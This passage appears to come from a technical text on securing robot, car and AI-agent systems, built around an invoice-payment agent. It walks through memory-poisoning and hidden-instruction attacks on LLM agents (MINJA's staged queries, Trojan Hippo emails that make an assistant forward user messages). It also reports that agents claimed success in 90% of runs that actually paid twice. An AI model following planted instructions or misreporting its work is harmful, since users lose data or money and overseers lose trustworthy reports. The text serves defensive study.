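Kim and colleagues measured an early version of ROS 2 on two laptop-class computers. Encryption almost doubled the delay in some tests over a cable, and it cut throughput by almost half over both cable and Wi-Fi. A virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts all traffic between two machines, reduced performance considerably less. But a VPN doesn't restrict which topics a component can send messages on, so it wouldn't stop a hijacked camera from sending motor commands.

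More recent figures are much lower. In *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication*, Gambo, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial version of DDS that ROS 2 supports, but without using ROS. Over Wi-Fi, security raised the average delay from 1.9 to 2.1 milliseconds for 32-byte messages and from 3.5 to 4.0 milliseconds for 8,192-byte messages. Security hardly changed throughput when the software batched many small messages, because it encrypted each batch as a whole. The slowdown was most noticeable for small messages sent singly over a cable, where the network itself adds little delay.

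The two experiments used different software and hardware, and Kim and colleagues ran theirs inside virtual machines, so the difference in results doesn't measure progress in DDS. For a controller that runs 100 times a second, an extra half millisecond takes up a twentieth of each cycle, which most robots can probably tolerate.

### Flaws in secure ROS 2

In 2022, Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, looked for ways around these protections. They built a formal model of how ROS 2 nodes communicate and had a program search it for states that broke the security rules. They assumed that one robot in a team was malicious and had a valid certificate. The search led them to four flaws:

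- Old permissions: when the owner issues a new permissions file, the old one still has a valid signature. A robot can keep a copy and go on using it.
- No restart: new permissions take effect only when a node restarts, so a malicious robot can simply keep its nodes running.
- Visible connections: by default, the software signed the outer part of each message but did not encrypt it. An eavesdropper could work out which nodes used which topics.
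- Revealing files: many official examples of permissions files also listed what other nodes were allowed to do.

The first two flaws have physical consequences. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot got a new permissions file for each area it was sent to. It kept the old files, so it could operate the automatic doors in every area, and it closed them on other robots. In a simulated delivery task, a robot kept its access to a topic that now belonged to another robot and published false positions there more often than the other robot published true ones. The control station planned a route from the false position, and the other robot followed it into an obstacle. Deng and colleagues repeated the attacks on three real Turtlebots. The victim hit walls and other robots, or stopped moving if its obstacle avoidance was on.

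The project page, *secure sros2*, reports that the developers added certificate revocation to the test version of ROS 2 in July 2022. But the paper describes the change as instructions for revoking certificates by hand and says that a complete, automatic solution did not yet exist.

Deng and colleagues proposed encrypting each message separately for the nodes allowed to read it and having receivers check the sender's signature against the owner's current list, which makes old permissions files useless. Their scheme added about 4 milliseconds to each message and raised the processor load of a navigating robot from 42.5% to 62.9%. They wrote their program in Python, and a faster language would reduce the load.

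In *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (2025), Xia, Gao and Shi studied robots that run software from several suppliers and found that revocation was still difficult. An owner who wanted to withdraw a set of key files had to either wait for them to expire, or replace them on every device and restart the nodes. Xia and colleagues also found that a malicious node could use internal functions of ROS 2 to start a new node that did not inherit its restrictions and could switch security off or use any leaked key files. This matters because robot developers rely heavily on outside packages, which 45 of the 54 open-source projects in the study used.

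They also point out that when several nodes have permission to publish on the same topic, subscribers can't tell which of them sent a message. Some robots still run a bridge that copies messages between ROS 2 and ROS 1. ROS 1 has no security, so an attacker there can send messages through the bridge to protected ROS 2 topics.

### Cars: the CAN bus and SecOC

A car contains dozens of small computers called control units, which run the brakes, engine, steering and so on. Most of them communicate over a Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared pair of wires. Each message, called a frame, begins with an identifier that gives the kind of data, such as wheel speed, followed by up to 64 bits of data and a checksum.

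Nothing in the frame identifies the sender. Any unit can send a frame with any identifier, and every other unit on the wires receives it. The checksum doesn't prevent forgery, because anyone can compute it. An attacker who takes over an entertainment system that can reach the same wires can send wheel speeds that look exactly like the real sensor's.

Message authentication codes (MACs) would help, but a common one, built from the cipher AES, produces a 128-bit tag, twice the size of the data field. Even a tag cut to 64 bits would fill a frame of its own, and *CANTO* (2019), a proposal to hide authentication data in the timing of frames, points out that one extra frame for every message doubles the traffic. The industry instead cuts the tag further so that it fits into the same frame as the data. The Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC) module from AUTOSAR, a partnership that sets standards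 for car software, sends only part of the tag. In the AUTOSAR profile that *TOUCAN* (2021) follows, the tag has 24 bits, which leaves 40 for data.

SecOC prevents replays with a counter, the freshness value, which increases with every frame. Sending the full counter would take up too much room. *CINNAMON* (2021), a proposal to add encryption to SecOC, explains that sender and receiver both keep the whole counter and the sender computes the MAC over the data and the counter, but the frame carries only the counter's last few bits. Using 8 bits for the counter and 24 for the MAC leaves half of the data field for the data.

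Suppose the last frame that the brakes accepted had counter 1,000. Its last 8 bits are 232, the remainder when 1,000 is divided by 256. The next frame carries 233, so the brakes calculate that the full counter is 1,001 and check the tag with that number. If an attacker then replays the earlier frame, which carries 232, the brakes calculate a counter of 1,256, because the counter can only increase and that is the next number that ends in those bits. The check fails because the old tag was made for 1,000. If the brakes miss 256 or more frames in a row, they calculate the wrong counter for the next frame, and the two units have to synchronise their counters again.

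SecOC can't distinguish between units that share a key. If the dashboard, the brakes and the wheel-speed sensor share one, an attacker who controls the dashboard can send the brakes forged wheel speeds. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) describes the same weakness in two newer protocols for car networks and calls such forgery a masquerade attack. DDS also has this weakness when several nodes read one topic, although Kim and colleagues mention that DDS Security can add a separate tag for each reader.

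### Guessing a 24-bit tag

A 24-bit tag has 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible values, so a random guess is right once in about 16.8 million attempts. After n guesses, the chance that at least one was right is

1 − (1 − 1/2^24)^n.

With a 24-bit tag, an attacker who guesses at random has a 50% chance of getting a forged frame accepted after about 11.6 million guesses. At 100 forged frames a second, that would take a little over 32 hours. It would take less than eight minutes with a 16-bit tag and almost a year with a 32-bit tag.

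The attacker can't test guesses on their own computer, because that would require the key. They have to send each guess to the receiver as a real frame, so the speed of the wires limits how fast they can guess. CAN often runs at 500,000 bits a second, and a frame with a full data field takes at least 111 bits, including the gap after it. That allows at most about 4,500 guesses a second, which would give the attacker an even chance of guessing correctly within 43 minutes. But guessing at that rate would fill the wires completely, and the car would detect that its other messages were no longer getting through.

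A receiver can also count failures and stop accepting a type of frame after too many bad tags. With a limit of 100, the attacker's chance of success would be about 1 in 168,000. But anyone could then disable the brakes' wheel-speed readings by sending 100 bad frames. For a safety function, it is usually better to raise an alarm and switch to a simpler mode of operation.

An attacker who guesses a tag correctly gets only one frame accepted, because the next frame has a new counter value and needs a new tag. The real sensor keeps sending correct readings many times a second, so one false wheel speed among hundreds of true ones may have no effect. But a single false command to unlock the doors would be enough for a thief, so such commands need longer tags. The invoice agent sends payment orders over an ordinary network, so there is no reason to shorten its tags.

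### False signals at the sensor

An authentication tag protects data only from the moment a component computes the tag. If the data is already false by then, the tag will still be valid.

Many self-driving cars use LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures how long each echo takes to return. An echo after 100 nanoseconds means something is 15 metres away. The sensor combines thousands of these measurements into a cloud of points. It can't distinguish an echo of its own pulse from a pulse that someone else fires, so an attacker with a laser and good timing can create points where there is nothing. They can also flood the sensor with rapid pulses that mask the real echoes, which makes objects disappear from the cloud.

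*SLAMSpoof* (2025), which studies how such attacks mislead a car about its own position, reports that early experiments added a few hundred false points. The strongest attack of this kind it cites could compromise 99% of the points within an 83-degree arc, about 7,000 points. Another removed almost every point within 80 degrees. Each arc covers more than a fifth of the circle around the car, enough to contain a pedestrian or a truck.

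*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) attacked LiDAR without a laser, using flat mirrors to redirect the sensor's own pulses. The mirrors created phantom obstacles and hid real ones, which led to hazardous driving in tests with Autoware, an open-source driving system. *SoK* (2025), an analysis of attacks on car sensors, traces how a missed object can lead to a planning error and then a collision, particularly if the car relies more on its LiDAR than on its other sensors.

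DDS Security or SecOC would deliver these false points intact and prove that they came from the car's own LiDAR. Cryptography cannot detect the problem, but a car can compare the LiDAR data with data from cameras and radar, which the same mirror or laser may not fool.

A valid tag also doesn't show that the data an agent reads from a document or screen is correct. Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots, and a web page can draw a fake system window with a convincing "Update approved" message. The screenshot shows exactly what was on the screen, and its tag is valid. Similarly, a perception component can extract the false supplier's name and an amount of 4,800 euros from a forged invoice, compute a correct tag, and send the record to the harness. The tag would also be valid if the component misread 4,800 as 4,300.

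### Signing data at its source

The remedy is to sign the data before it reaches the agent. A camera can sign a photograph as it takes it, and a supplier can sign an invoice before emailing it. The agent then checks that signature instead of trusting whoever delivered the file.

Several camera makers follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Nikon (2024) announced a C2PA update for its Z6III that would make it easier to verify that an image was authentic. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack showed how to get around this protection. The camera can combine two exposures into one picture, and the first can be an existing file. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how he chose a photo from a camera without C2PA, then took a black second exposure with the lens cap on. The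 camera signed the result, and the industry's online verification tool accepted it. He later did the same with an AI-generated picture.

Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken, without obtaining its private key. Nikon suspended its signing service, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) notes that this only stopped photographers from installing new certificates. Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The effect of revocation depends on the people who check the pictures, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that other verification sites still accepted the fakes.

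Even a camera without this flaw would sign a photograph of a forged document. Its signature covers only what the sensor recorded, so it cannot show whether someone staged the scene.

An invoice signed by the supplier gives the invoice agent better evidence, because the supplier knows what it is owed. Someone who breaks into the email system can no longer change the amount or send invoices in the supplier's name. For this to work, the company has to get the supplier's public key separately, such as when it signs the contract, and the agent must reject unsigned invoices from any supplier that normally signs.

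The supplier's signature covers the PDF but not the short record the perception component makes from it. The harness would miss an error or falsification in that record unless it also received the original and checked the amount against it. Structured electronic invoices avoid this problem because the amount is a labelled field in the signed data, which software can read without a model.

If criminals break into the supplier's accounting system, they can issue genuinely signed invoices that list their own bank account. A dishonest supplier can sign an invoice for work it never did. The company can catch this only by comparing the invoice with its own orders and deliveries. A correctly signed invoice may also contain hostile instructions for the model that reads it.

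## Memory: protecting what an agent stores and reads back

The invoice agent looks up an account number in memory for every payment, so anyone who can change that record can redirect money without forging an invoice. A stored record is in effect a message from the agent to itself, which it may not read for months. TLS protects the record on its way to and from the database, but while it is stored there, a dishonest administrator, a thief with the database password or a faulty script can change it.

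An agent's memory is often spread over several stores, and each needs its own protection. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that run on a user's own devices. Temporary data goes into Redis, which keeps it in RAM; recent conversations go into a small SQLite database; and long-term knowledge goes into a vector database.

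### Altered, swapped and outdated records

The simplest protection is a MAC on each record. The harness computes HMAC(K, record) with a key K that the database doesn't have, stores the tag next to the record, and checks it after every read, so it can detect a change such as an altered account number. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example of a signed memory entry, which also lets the reader detect any change without trusting the storage system.

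Suppose the tag covers only the account number. A dishonest supplier, Costa, with access to the database, could copy Costa's account number and its tag into the row of another supplier, Brandt. The tag would still be valid, and Costa would receive Brandt's 4,800 euros. The harness prevents this by computing the tag over the supplier's identifier as well as the record, as in HMAC(K, supplier ∥ record), with length prefixes as for payment orders.

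An attacker can also restore an old record. If Brandt closed an account in May because criminals had taken it over, someone who kept a copy of the April row can put it back, together with its genuine tag. This is a replay, but a list of used nonces doesn't help, because the harness has good reason to read the same record many times. Instead, the harness gives each record a version number and computes

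tag = HMAC(K, supplier ∥ version ∥ record).

The harness also keeps the current version number where the database attacker can't change it, such as on another machine or in a hardware counter that can only go up. If the row has version 6 and the counter is at 7, it rejects the row.

The harness should write the new record before raising the counter. If it crashes between the two steps, it later finds, for example, a validly tagged version 7 and a counter at 6, and can safely raise the counter. If it raised the counter first, a crash would leave an old record and a new counter, which looks the same as an attack. Restoring a backup also looks like an attack, so an operator has to approve it.

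*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a system that signs changes to memory records as well as the records themselves. Each memory has a weight that affects how often the agent retrieves it. Whenever a weight changes, the system signs the old weight, the new weight and a link to the memory's signed history, so a reviewer can tell an authorised change from a direct edit of the database. The median time for 20 measured changes was 4.9 milliseconds, and each took up just under a kilobyte.

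### Deleted records, hash chains and Merkle trees

If an attacker deletes Brandt's row, the database correctly returns nothing, and the agent may fall back on the account number in a forged invoice. A harness that kept a separate counter for every supplier would detect the deletion, but for a million records it would have to store a million counters safely outside the database. With a hash chain or Merkle tree, it only has to store one short value there.

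In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses one to keep its record of an agent's actions in order. Removing or changing an entry breaks the link from the next one. An attacker can still delete entries from the end without breaking a link, so someone has to keep the latest hash outside the database. A chain suits a log, but checking one old entry against the latest hash means recomputing every link in between.

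A Merkle tree makes that check much shorter. Suppose the memory holds records for four suppliers in alphabetical order: Adler, Brandt, Costa and Dubois. The harness hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs:

```
h1 = H(0 ∥ Adler's record)     h2 = H(0 ∥ Brandt's record)
h3 = H(0 ∥ Costa's record)     h4 = H(0 ∥ Dubois's record)

left  = H(1 ∥ h1 ∥ h2)
right = H(1 ∥ h3 ∥ h4)
root  = H(1 ∥ left ∥ right)
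```

The leading 0 or 1 stops an attacker from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. The harness keeps only the 32-byte root outside the database.

To look up Costa, the harness requests Costa's record, h4 and left. It hashes the record to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get right, and combines left with right to get the root. If the attacker has changed the record or restored an old version, the result won't match the stored root unless the attacker has found two inputs with the same hash. When Costa changes banks, the harness first checks the old record this way, then uses the same h4 and left to compute the new root.

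Now suppose the attacker deletes Costa's record and the database reports that no such supplier exists. Because the records are in alphabetical order, the harness can require proof that two adjacent records fall on either side of where Costa would be. The database can prove that Brandt is second, using h1 and right, and that Dubois is fourth, using h3 and left. It can't prove that they are adjacent, so the harness detects the deletion.

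Checking one record in a hash tree of 1,048,576 records takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. However, every write changes the root, so two parts of the agent can't update memory at the same time without coordinating. Even a signed root needs to be kept outside the database, because an attacker could otherwise restore an old copy of the whole database along with its old signed root. *MemMark* (2026) signs a root for each session and stores with every record the hashes needed to check it, so a record can still be checked if others are lost.

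Companies sometimes have to delete records, for instance when the law requires it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) adds a "tombstone", an entry that names the deleted record and the reason, and keeps the original's hash in the tree. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) offers a choice between keeping such proofs and accepting a date before which nobody can check the history. A leftover hash can reveal what was deleted. If the record was an eight-digit account number, for example, anyone could hash all 100 million possible values and find the match. To prevent this, the record should include a long random value that the company deletes along with it.

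All this takes little time. Ouyang and Hou measured 82 microseconds to check a signed record and 214 to write one. Producing a Merkle proof took 16 microseconds with 16 records and 299 with 256. They attribute the increase to the tree's depth, but the depth only doubled while the time rose 18-fold, so their software probably rebuilds much of the tree for each proof. Storing the intermediate hashes should avoid that work in a larger memory.

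But such protection is rare, at least for records of what agents have done. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed made it possible to detect tampering with these records.

### Summaries, embeddings and similarity search

Agents often store a summary instead of the original text. The original's authentication tag doesn't cover the summary, so the harness has to make a new tag, which proves only that the agent wrote the summary. If the summary repeats a hostile instruction from the original, the new tag authenticates that instruction as the agent's own writing.

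Ouyang and Hou tested a memory protected by signatures and a Merkle tree. It rejected records from an outsider without a registered key, but accepted poisoned records that came in through the agent's normal write path, as well as summaries of hostile text. These tests were scripted, so they show which attacks get past signatures but not how often those attacks would succeed against a real model. In a test with live models, the agent summarised a supplier's document in one session and read only the summary in the next. Without any defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the attacker's tool call in 5 of 20 trials, while GPT-5.2 never did. Ouyang and Hou propose recording which earlier entries each new memory came from.

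A tag on a whole document can't verify a single passage split from it. The harness can instead tag each passage separately, or make the passages the leaves of a Merkle tree and sign its root.

Vector databases find records by comparing embeddings. An attacker who changes only a record's embedding can make it appear in answer to the wrong question, or never appear at all, while the text and its tag stay intact. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends one signature over both:

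signature = Sign(H(text) ∥ embedding ∥ time ∥ author).

The memory component checks each record's signature before any of its text reaches the prompt. This stops only attackers who can't get a signature, so the survey goes too far in presenting it as a way to eliminate poisoning of the database. Signing also creates work when a company changes its embedding model, because every vector changes and needs a new signature. The program that re-signs the records must check the old signatures first, or it will sign whatever an attacker has added.

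Valid signatures on search results don't show that the database returned the closest matches. A compromised database can leave out the closest match and return five genuine but less relevant records. The sorted Merkle tree can prove that a supplier has no record, but it can't prove that no closer embedding exists. The invoice agent should therefore look up bank details by supplier number and use similarity search only for less critical information, such as notes on how a supplier lays out its invoices.

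### Reasoning that the client stores for the provider

Model providers have a similar problem when they leave data with their customers. Anthropic's model Claude can reason before it answers. The client stores this reasoning in "thinking blocks" and sends it back with the next request. Without protection, a client could edit a block so that Claude appeared to have already approved a payment.

According to Anthropic's documentation, each thinking block has a signature field that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and the client must return this field unchanged. The field is used to verify that Claude generated the block, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer describes getting a signature error while connecting an OpenClaw agent to Claude.

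For some accounts and models, the check also covers the context. According to an Anthropic support article, the API returns an error if anyone has changed the system prompt, tools or messages before a thinking block. This works like the supplier's identifier in a record's MAC, because it stops a client from moving genuine reasoning into a different conversation. The client can instead choose to drop the affected blocks, and the request then goes through.

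The check therefore protects the rest of the conversation poorly. AWS notes that clients are only required to return thinking blocks when they combine extended thinking with tools. In other cases, an attacker with access to a stored conversation could change a message and delete the blocks that would have exposed the change. A company that stores its agent's conversations still needs its own MAC on them.

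OpenAI's encrypted reasoning items and Google's thought signatures also have the client store reasoning data and return it later. The three providers may treat changed or missing data differently.

### Poisoning memory with valid tags

An attacker can avoid all these checks by getting the agent to write the false record itself. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can do this just by asking questions. Their attack, MINJA, targets agents that store past queries, and the reasoning used to answer them, in a memory shared by all users. For each new query, the agent retrieves the most similar records as examples to imitate.

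Suppose the attacker wants a medical agent to fetch patient B's prescriptions whenever someone asks about patient A. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds that A's data is now saved under B, so the agent should refer to B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, looks up B, and stores the exchange.
2. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the added text. The agent retrieves its earlier answers and imitates them, so it keeps making the false connection.
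3. Eventually, the stored question looks completely ordinary. When a real user asks about patient A, the agent retrieves this record and follows its reasoning.

Dong and colleagues ran nine versions of the attack on each agent, typically mixing 15 attack queries with 50 ordinary ones. The table shows the average share of attack queries that produced the malicious reasoning and the share of later victim queries that did the same.

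| Agent and model | What the attack substitutes | Injection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, GPT-4 | One patient for another | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, GPT-4 | One medicine for another | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4 | One product for another | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | One product for another | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| General questions, GPT-4 | A wrong answer | 100.0% | 68.9% |
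| General questions, GPT-4o | A wrong answer | 100.0% | 68.9% |

Overall, injection succeeded 98.2% of the time and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time. These memories were small, and the attack may succeed less often against a fuller memory. When the researchers raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, its success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the patient records but stayed above 80% for medicines and shopping.

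Filtering the queries worked badly. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the specific trick used on the medical agent, and it caught 131 of 135 attack queries about patients but none of those aimed at the shopping agent. When told to flag anything risky, GPT-4o caught 123 of the 135 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. Giving each user a separate memory would stop the basic attack. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could take over someone's account, but that is much harder than asking questions. The invoice agent wouldn't gain much from separate memories, because suppliers can reach its memory by email.

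Saidi's experiments show the same weakness in a memory that returns only records with verified signatures. Saidi added 500 poisoned passages aimed at 100 questions. When the system did not act on its detector's warnings about suspicious passages, poisoned passages appeared among the top five results for 94 questions, and the agent answered only 40% correctly. When it acted on them, no poisoned passages appeared and accuracy rose to 65%. The detector looks for several passages from one session with the same unusual opening, so an attacker who varied the wording might avoid detection.

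Newer attacks can stay inactive until a later session. In Trojan Hippo, a benchmark by Das and colleagues (2026), an attacker emails an assistant, which stores an instruction hidden in the email. When the user mentions a subject such as tax or health in a later session, the assistant forwards the user's message to the attacker. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of up to 85% to 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini without a defence, with no decline after 100 harmless sessions in between.

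In Jiang and colleagues' own tests, the attack's success rate depended heavily on the model. With a memory that retrieves passages by similarity, the attack succeeded in 80% of cases on Kimi K2.5, 20% on GPT-5.4 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5. The benchmark has only 20 test cases for each type of memory, so the true rate could be above 10% even where no attack succeeded.

### PerMIT: keeping untrusted memory away from the model

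PerMIT, the defence that Jiang and colleagues propose, trusts only what the user types or explicitly confirms. The harness labels everything else untrusted, including emails, web pages and tool results. The model that plans and calls tools never sees untrusted text. A second model, the quarantined reader, can search that text but can't call any tools. The planning model receives only a handle, a meaningless reference such as "h3", and works with memory through seven operations:

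| Operation | What it does | What the planning model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| write | Stores a note by the planning model | An acknowledgement |
| recall | Reads a stored item | The text if it is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| fill | Has the reader search untrusted memory | A handle |
| crystallize | Has the reader write a summary, which stays untrusted | A handle |
| display | Shows an item to the user | An acknowledgement |
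| confirm | Asks for approval of an exact value for a named tool | The decision, and access to the value if approved |
| evict | Deletes an item | An acknowledgement |

Suppose a supplier emails its account number to the invoice agent. The planning model uses "fill" to request the number and gets the handle h3, which looks the same whether or not the reader found anything. It then calls the "pay" tool with h3 as the account. The harness stops the call and shows the accountant the actual number, where it came from and the original task. If the accountant approves, the harness stores a confirmed copy for use with "pay" and makes the payment. A hostile instruction in the same email reaches the planning model only if someone approves it.

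Jiang and colleagues prove two guarantees. Under Action Integrity, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user either typed or approved, exactly as it stands, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same user input and random choices but different untrusted content:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

DT is the complete record of what the harness displayed for approval and the answers it received, and Beh is everything the planning model did. If DT is the same in both runs, Beh is too, so hidden text can influence the model only by changing something in that record.

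Action Integrity covers individual values, not whole payments. Once the accountant has approved Costa's account for one payment and 48,000 euros for another, the agent can pay Costa 48,000 euros without asking again. The payment tool still has to check that the account, amount and invoice belong together.

Both proofs assume that labels show the true source, stored items never change, and the display is accurate. Someone who can write directly to the database breaks the second assumption, unless the harness detects changes with MACs or a Merkle root kept outside the database. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever approves a value intends its use, which nobody can guarantee when the approver is another model.

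The researchers checked the core of the proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The check doesn't show that a particular harness follows the rules. For example, they found that the benchmark's code for a different defence didn't work as designed. It should have blocked outgoing email after the agent read untrusted text, but the email search tool recorded the read in one part of the program and the check on outgoing email looked in another. Two of 20 attacks on GLM-5 got through in each of two memory configurations.

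With PerMIT, Trojan Hippo attacks succeeded in at most 10% of cases on the four main models, even when the harness approved every request. This suggests that isolating the text provides much of the protection. No attacks succeeded when a model decided whether to approve requests, whether it was the agent's own model or one of two small Qwen models. The researchers didn't test attackers who repeatedly adapt their text to get past these models.

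The main drawback is that harmless requests get rejected. The agent's own model rejected 9% to 14% of them, and the small models rejected 8% to 32%. Jiang and colleagues also combined seven abilities into a usefulness score that drops sharply if any one of them fails. For Kimi K2.5, the score fell from 90 with perfect decisions to 50 with one of the small models. The harness asked for about one approval per task, but the researchers didn't measure how long people would need to review each one. The invoice agent might need more approvals, because most invoices have a new amount.

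To reduce this work, PerMIT lets users share approvals. An item that enough users have approved for a tool becomes available to everyone without further confirmation. In a simulation with 120 users, sharing saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%. Jiang and colleagues calculate that if ten approvals are required, a poisoned item has at most a 0.9% chance of being accepted on any one attempt. This assumes that honest reviewers catch at least 60% of poisoned items and that few reviewers are malicious. The risk rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if they all use the same model.

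## Execution: protecting tool calls, approvals and results

A tool call is only a few lines of text until the execution component acts on it. When the invoice agent's payment tool does so, money leaves the company's account and may be hard to get back. On its way from the model to the bank, the call goes through six steps:

1. Parsing: the harness reads the model's output as JSON and rejects a call with an unknown tool or with missing, extra or malformed arguments.
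2. Policy check: the harness compares the call with the company's rules. Suppose any payment above 1,000 euros needs a person's approval.
3. Approval: the harness stores the call and asks the accountant, who may answer hours later.
4. Dispatch: the harness adds a nonce, a timestamp and a MAC, and sends the order to the payment tool.
5. Execution: the payment tool checks the order and instructs the bank.
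6. Result: the tool reports back, and the harness puts the report into the next prompt.

The MAC protects the order only from step 4 onwards. If someone changes the stored call while the accountant is deciding, the harness will compute a valid MAC over the changed version.

### Binding an approval to one exact call

Developers usually build the approval step with a framework that pauses the agent and resumes it after a "yes". Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten such frameworks and tools in *Approve What, Exactly?*. They could measure whether the call could change during the pause in eight approval mechanisms. Three prevented changes, one prevented them only partly, and four did not prevent them. LangGraph and Agno, for example, execute whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes. Someone who can write to that state can replace the account number, so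 that the accountant's "yes" releases the wrong payment. OpenAI's framework compares the arguments with the ones it paused on and stops if they differ.

The remedy is to make the approval itself a signed message about one call:

```
digest   = H(tool ∥ arguments)
approval = Sign(accountant's key, digest ∥ approver ∥ expiry ∥ identifier)
```

The arguments need a canonical form and the fields need length prefixes, as in payment orders. For invoice 2071, the digest covers the tool name "pay", the account number 40718823 and the amount of 4,800 euros. The approval also contains the accountant's name, an expiry time such as five o'clock, and a random single-use identifier.

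The payment tool computes the digest from the order it is about to execute, not from a copy that came with the approval. It then checks the signature, the expiry time and whether this accountant may approve such a payment. Finally, in one indivisible step, it looks up the identifier and marks it as used. If anyone has changed a digit of the account number since the approval, the digest differs and the tool refuses to pay.

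European payment law has a similar rule called dynamic linking. The code a customer uses to confirm an online payment must be tied to the amount and payee the customer saw, and changing either invalidates the code.

The harness must not have access to the accountant's key, or an attacker who controlled the harness could approve their own payments. Kodathala and colleagues built a reference system, ASU, in which the agent cannot approve its own calls. A separate gateway stores the call and shows it to the user on their phone. The phone signs with a passkey, a private key it keeps for logging in, and the gateway then executes only the stored call. The signature also gives auditors a record they can check. Kodathala and colleagues found no such record in any of the ten products they audited.

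### What the approver sees

An accountant can approve an exact tool call and still misunderstand what it does. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, but the agent had been hijacked and added an attacker as a hidden recipient. The agent's description of the email left out the attacker, and all 15 language models acting as approvers approved the email. When the gateway instead listed the recipients from the call itself, all 15 refused.

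MCP's elicitation feature lets a server send the user a question during a task. The server supplies the wording, and the Python SDK passes it on unchanged. In a test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests.

Trusted software should therefore write the approval request from the tool call's arguments. The request should show every recipient, make invisible characters visible, and keep the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. In a test on a larger set of attacks, this format raised the share that the 15 models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

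No people took part in these experiments, so they don't show how often an accountant would notice a false recipient. An attacker can also send so many requests that a tired approver eventually accepts one. With a simulated human approver, this attack still worked against ASU in 45% to 60% of cases.

### Making a retry harmless

When a confirmation gets lost, the harness can't tell whether the payment failed, succeeded or is still on its way.

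Checking the account before resending a payment order doesn't rule out paying twice, as Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. Suppose the order has either been lost or been delayed, in which case the bank will carry it out in ten minutes. Until then, every check shows no payment in both cases. A harness that resends a lost order within those ten minutes will therefore also resend a delayed one, and the supplier will be paid twice. Waiting longer helps only if the harness knows the maximum delay.

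The solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the harness sends the same order again. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The payment tool handles an order as follows:

1. It looks up the key. If it has already completed that order, it returns the original confirmation. If the key is known but the amount or account is different, it rejects the order.
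2. If the key is new, it records the order as "in progress" before it contacts the bank.
3. It instructs the bank, using the same key if the bank accepts one.
4. It stores the bank's answer.

If the tool crashes after step 2, it finds an order "in progress" when it restarts and can't tell whether the bank has paid. It can safely repeat the instruction if the bank recognises the key. Otherwise it should query the bank and, if the answer could still change, leave the decision to a person.

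Li tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in a simulation of six services such as billing and email. When an action had succeeded but the confirmation timed out, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of cases, because they checked first. When the request was still under way, they repeated it in 56% of cases. Li then gave four of the models the same tasks with tools that accepted keys for every action that would otherwise be unsafe to repeat. The table shows how often the action happened twice.

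| What went wrong | Few tools accept keys | All these tools accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the confirmation timed out | 9% | 4% |
| The action succeeded, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| The request was still under way at the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates occurred when the model sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry. Delayed requests were retried with the original key 432 times, and no action happened twice. The harness should therefore set the key itself. The company also can't rely on the agent to report a double payment, because the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the cases with a duplicate.

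*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the action:

k = hash(agent, action type, contents, time bucket).

If an idempotency key is derived from a request's contents and a time bucket (a fixed interval, such as an hour), a retry that falls in the next hour would get a new key and could cause a second payment. Two genuine orders with the same contents in the same hour would share a key, and the second would have no effect. For the invoice agent, a hash of the supplier and the invoice number is a better key because neither changes with time.

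Retries conflict with single-use approvals. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for rules about what agents may do, an approval for one exact call is used up even if the tool fails. This prevents a double payment but requires a new approval for every retry. A company can avoid these repeated approvals by also using the approval's identifier as the idempotency key. The harness may then resend the order any number of times, and the tool pays at most once. After the approval expires, the tool can still return an earlier result but must not start a new payment.

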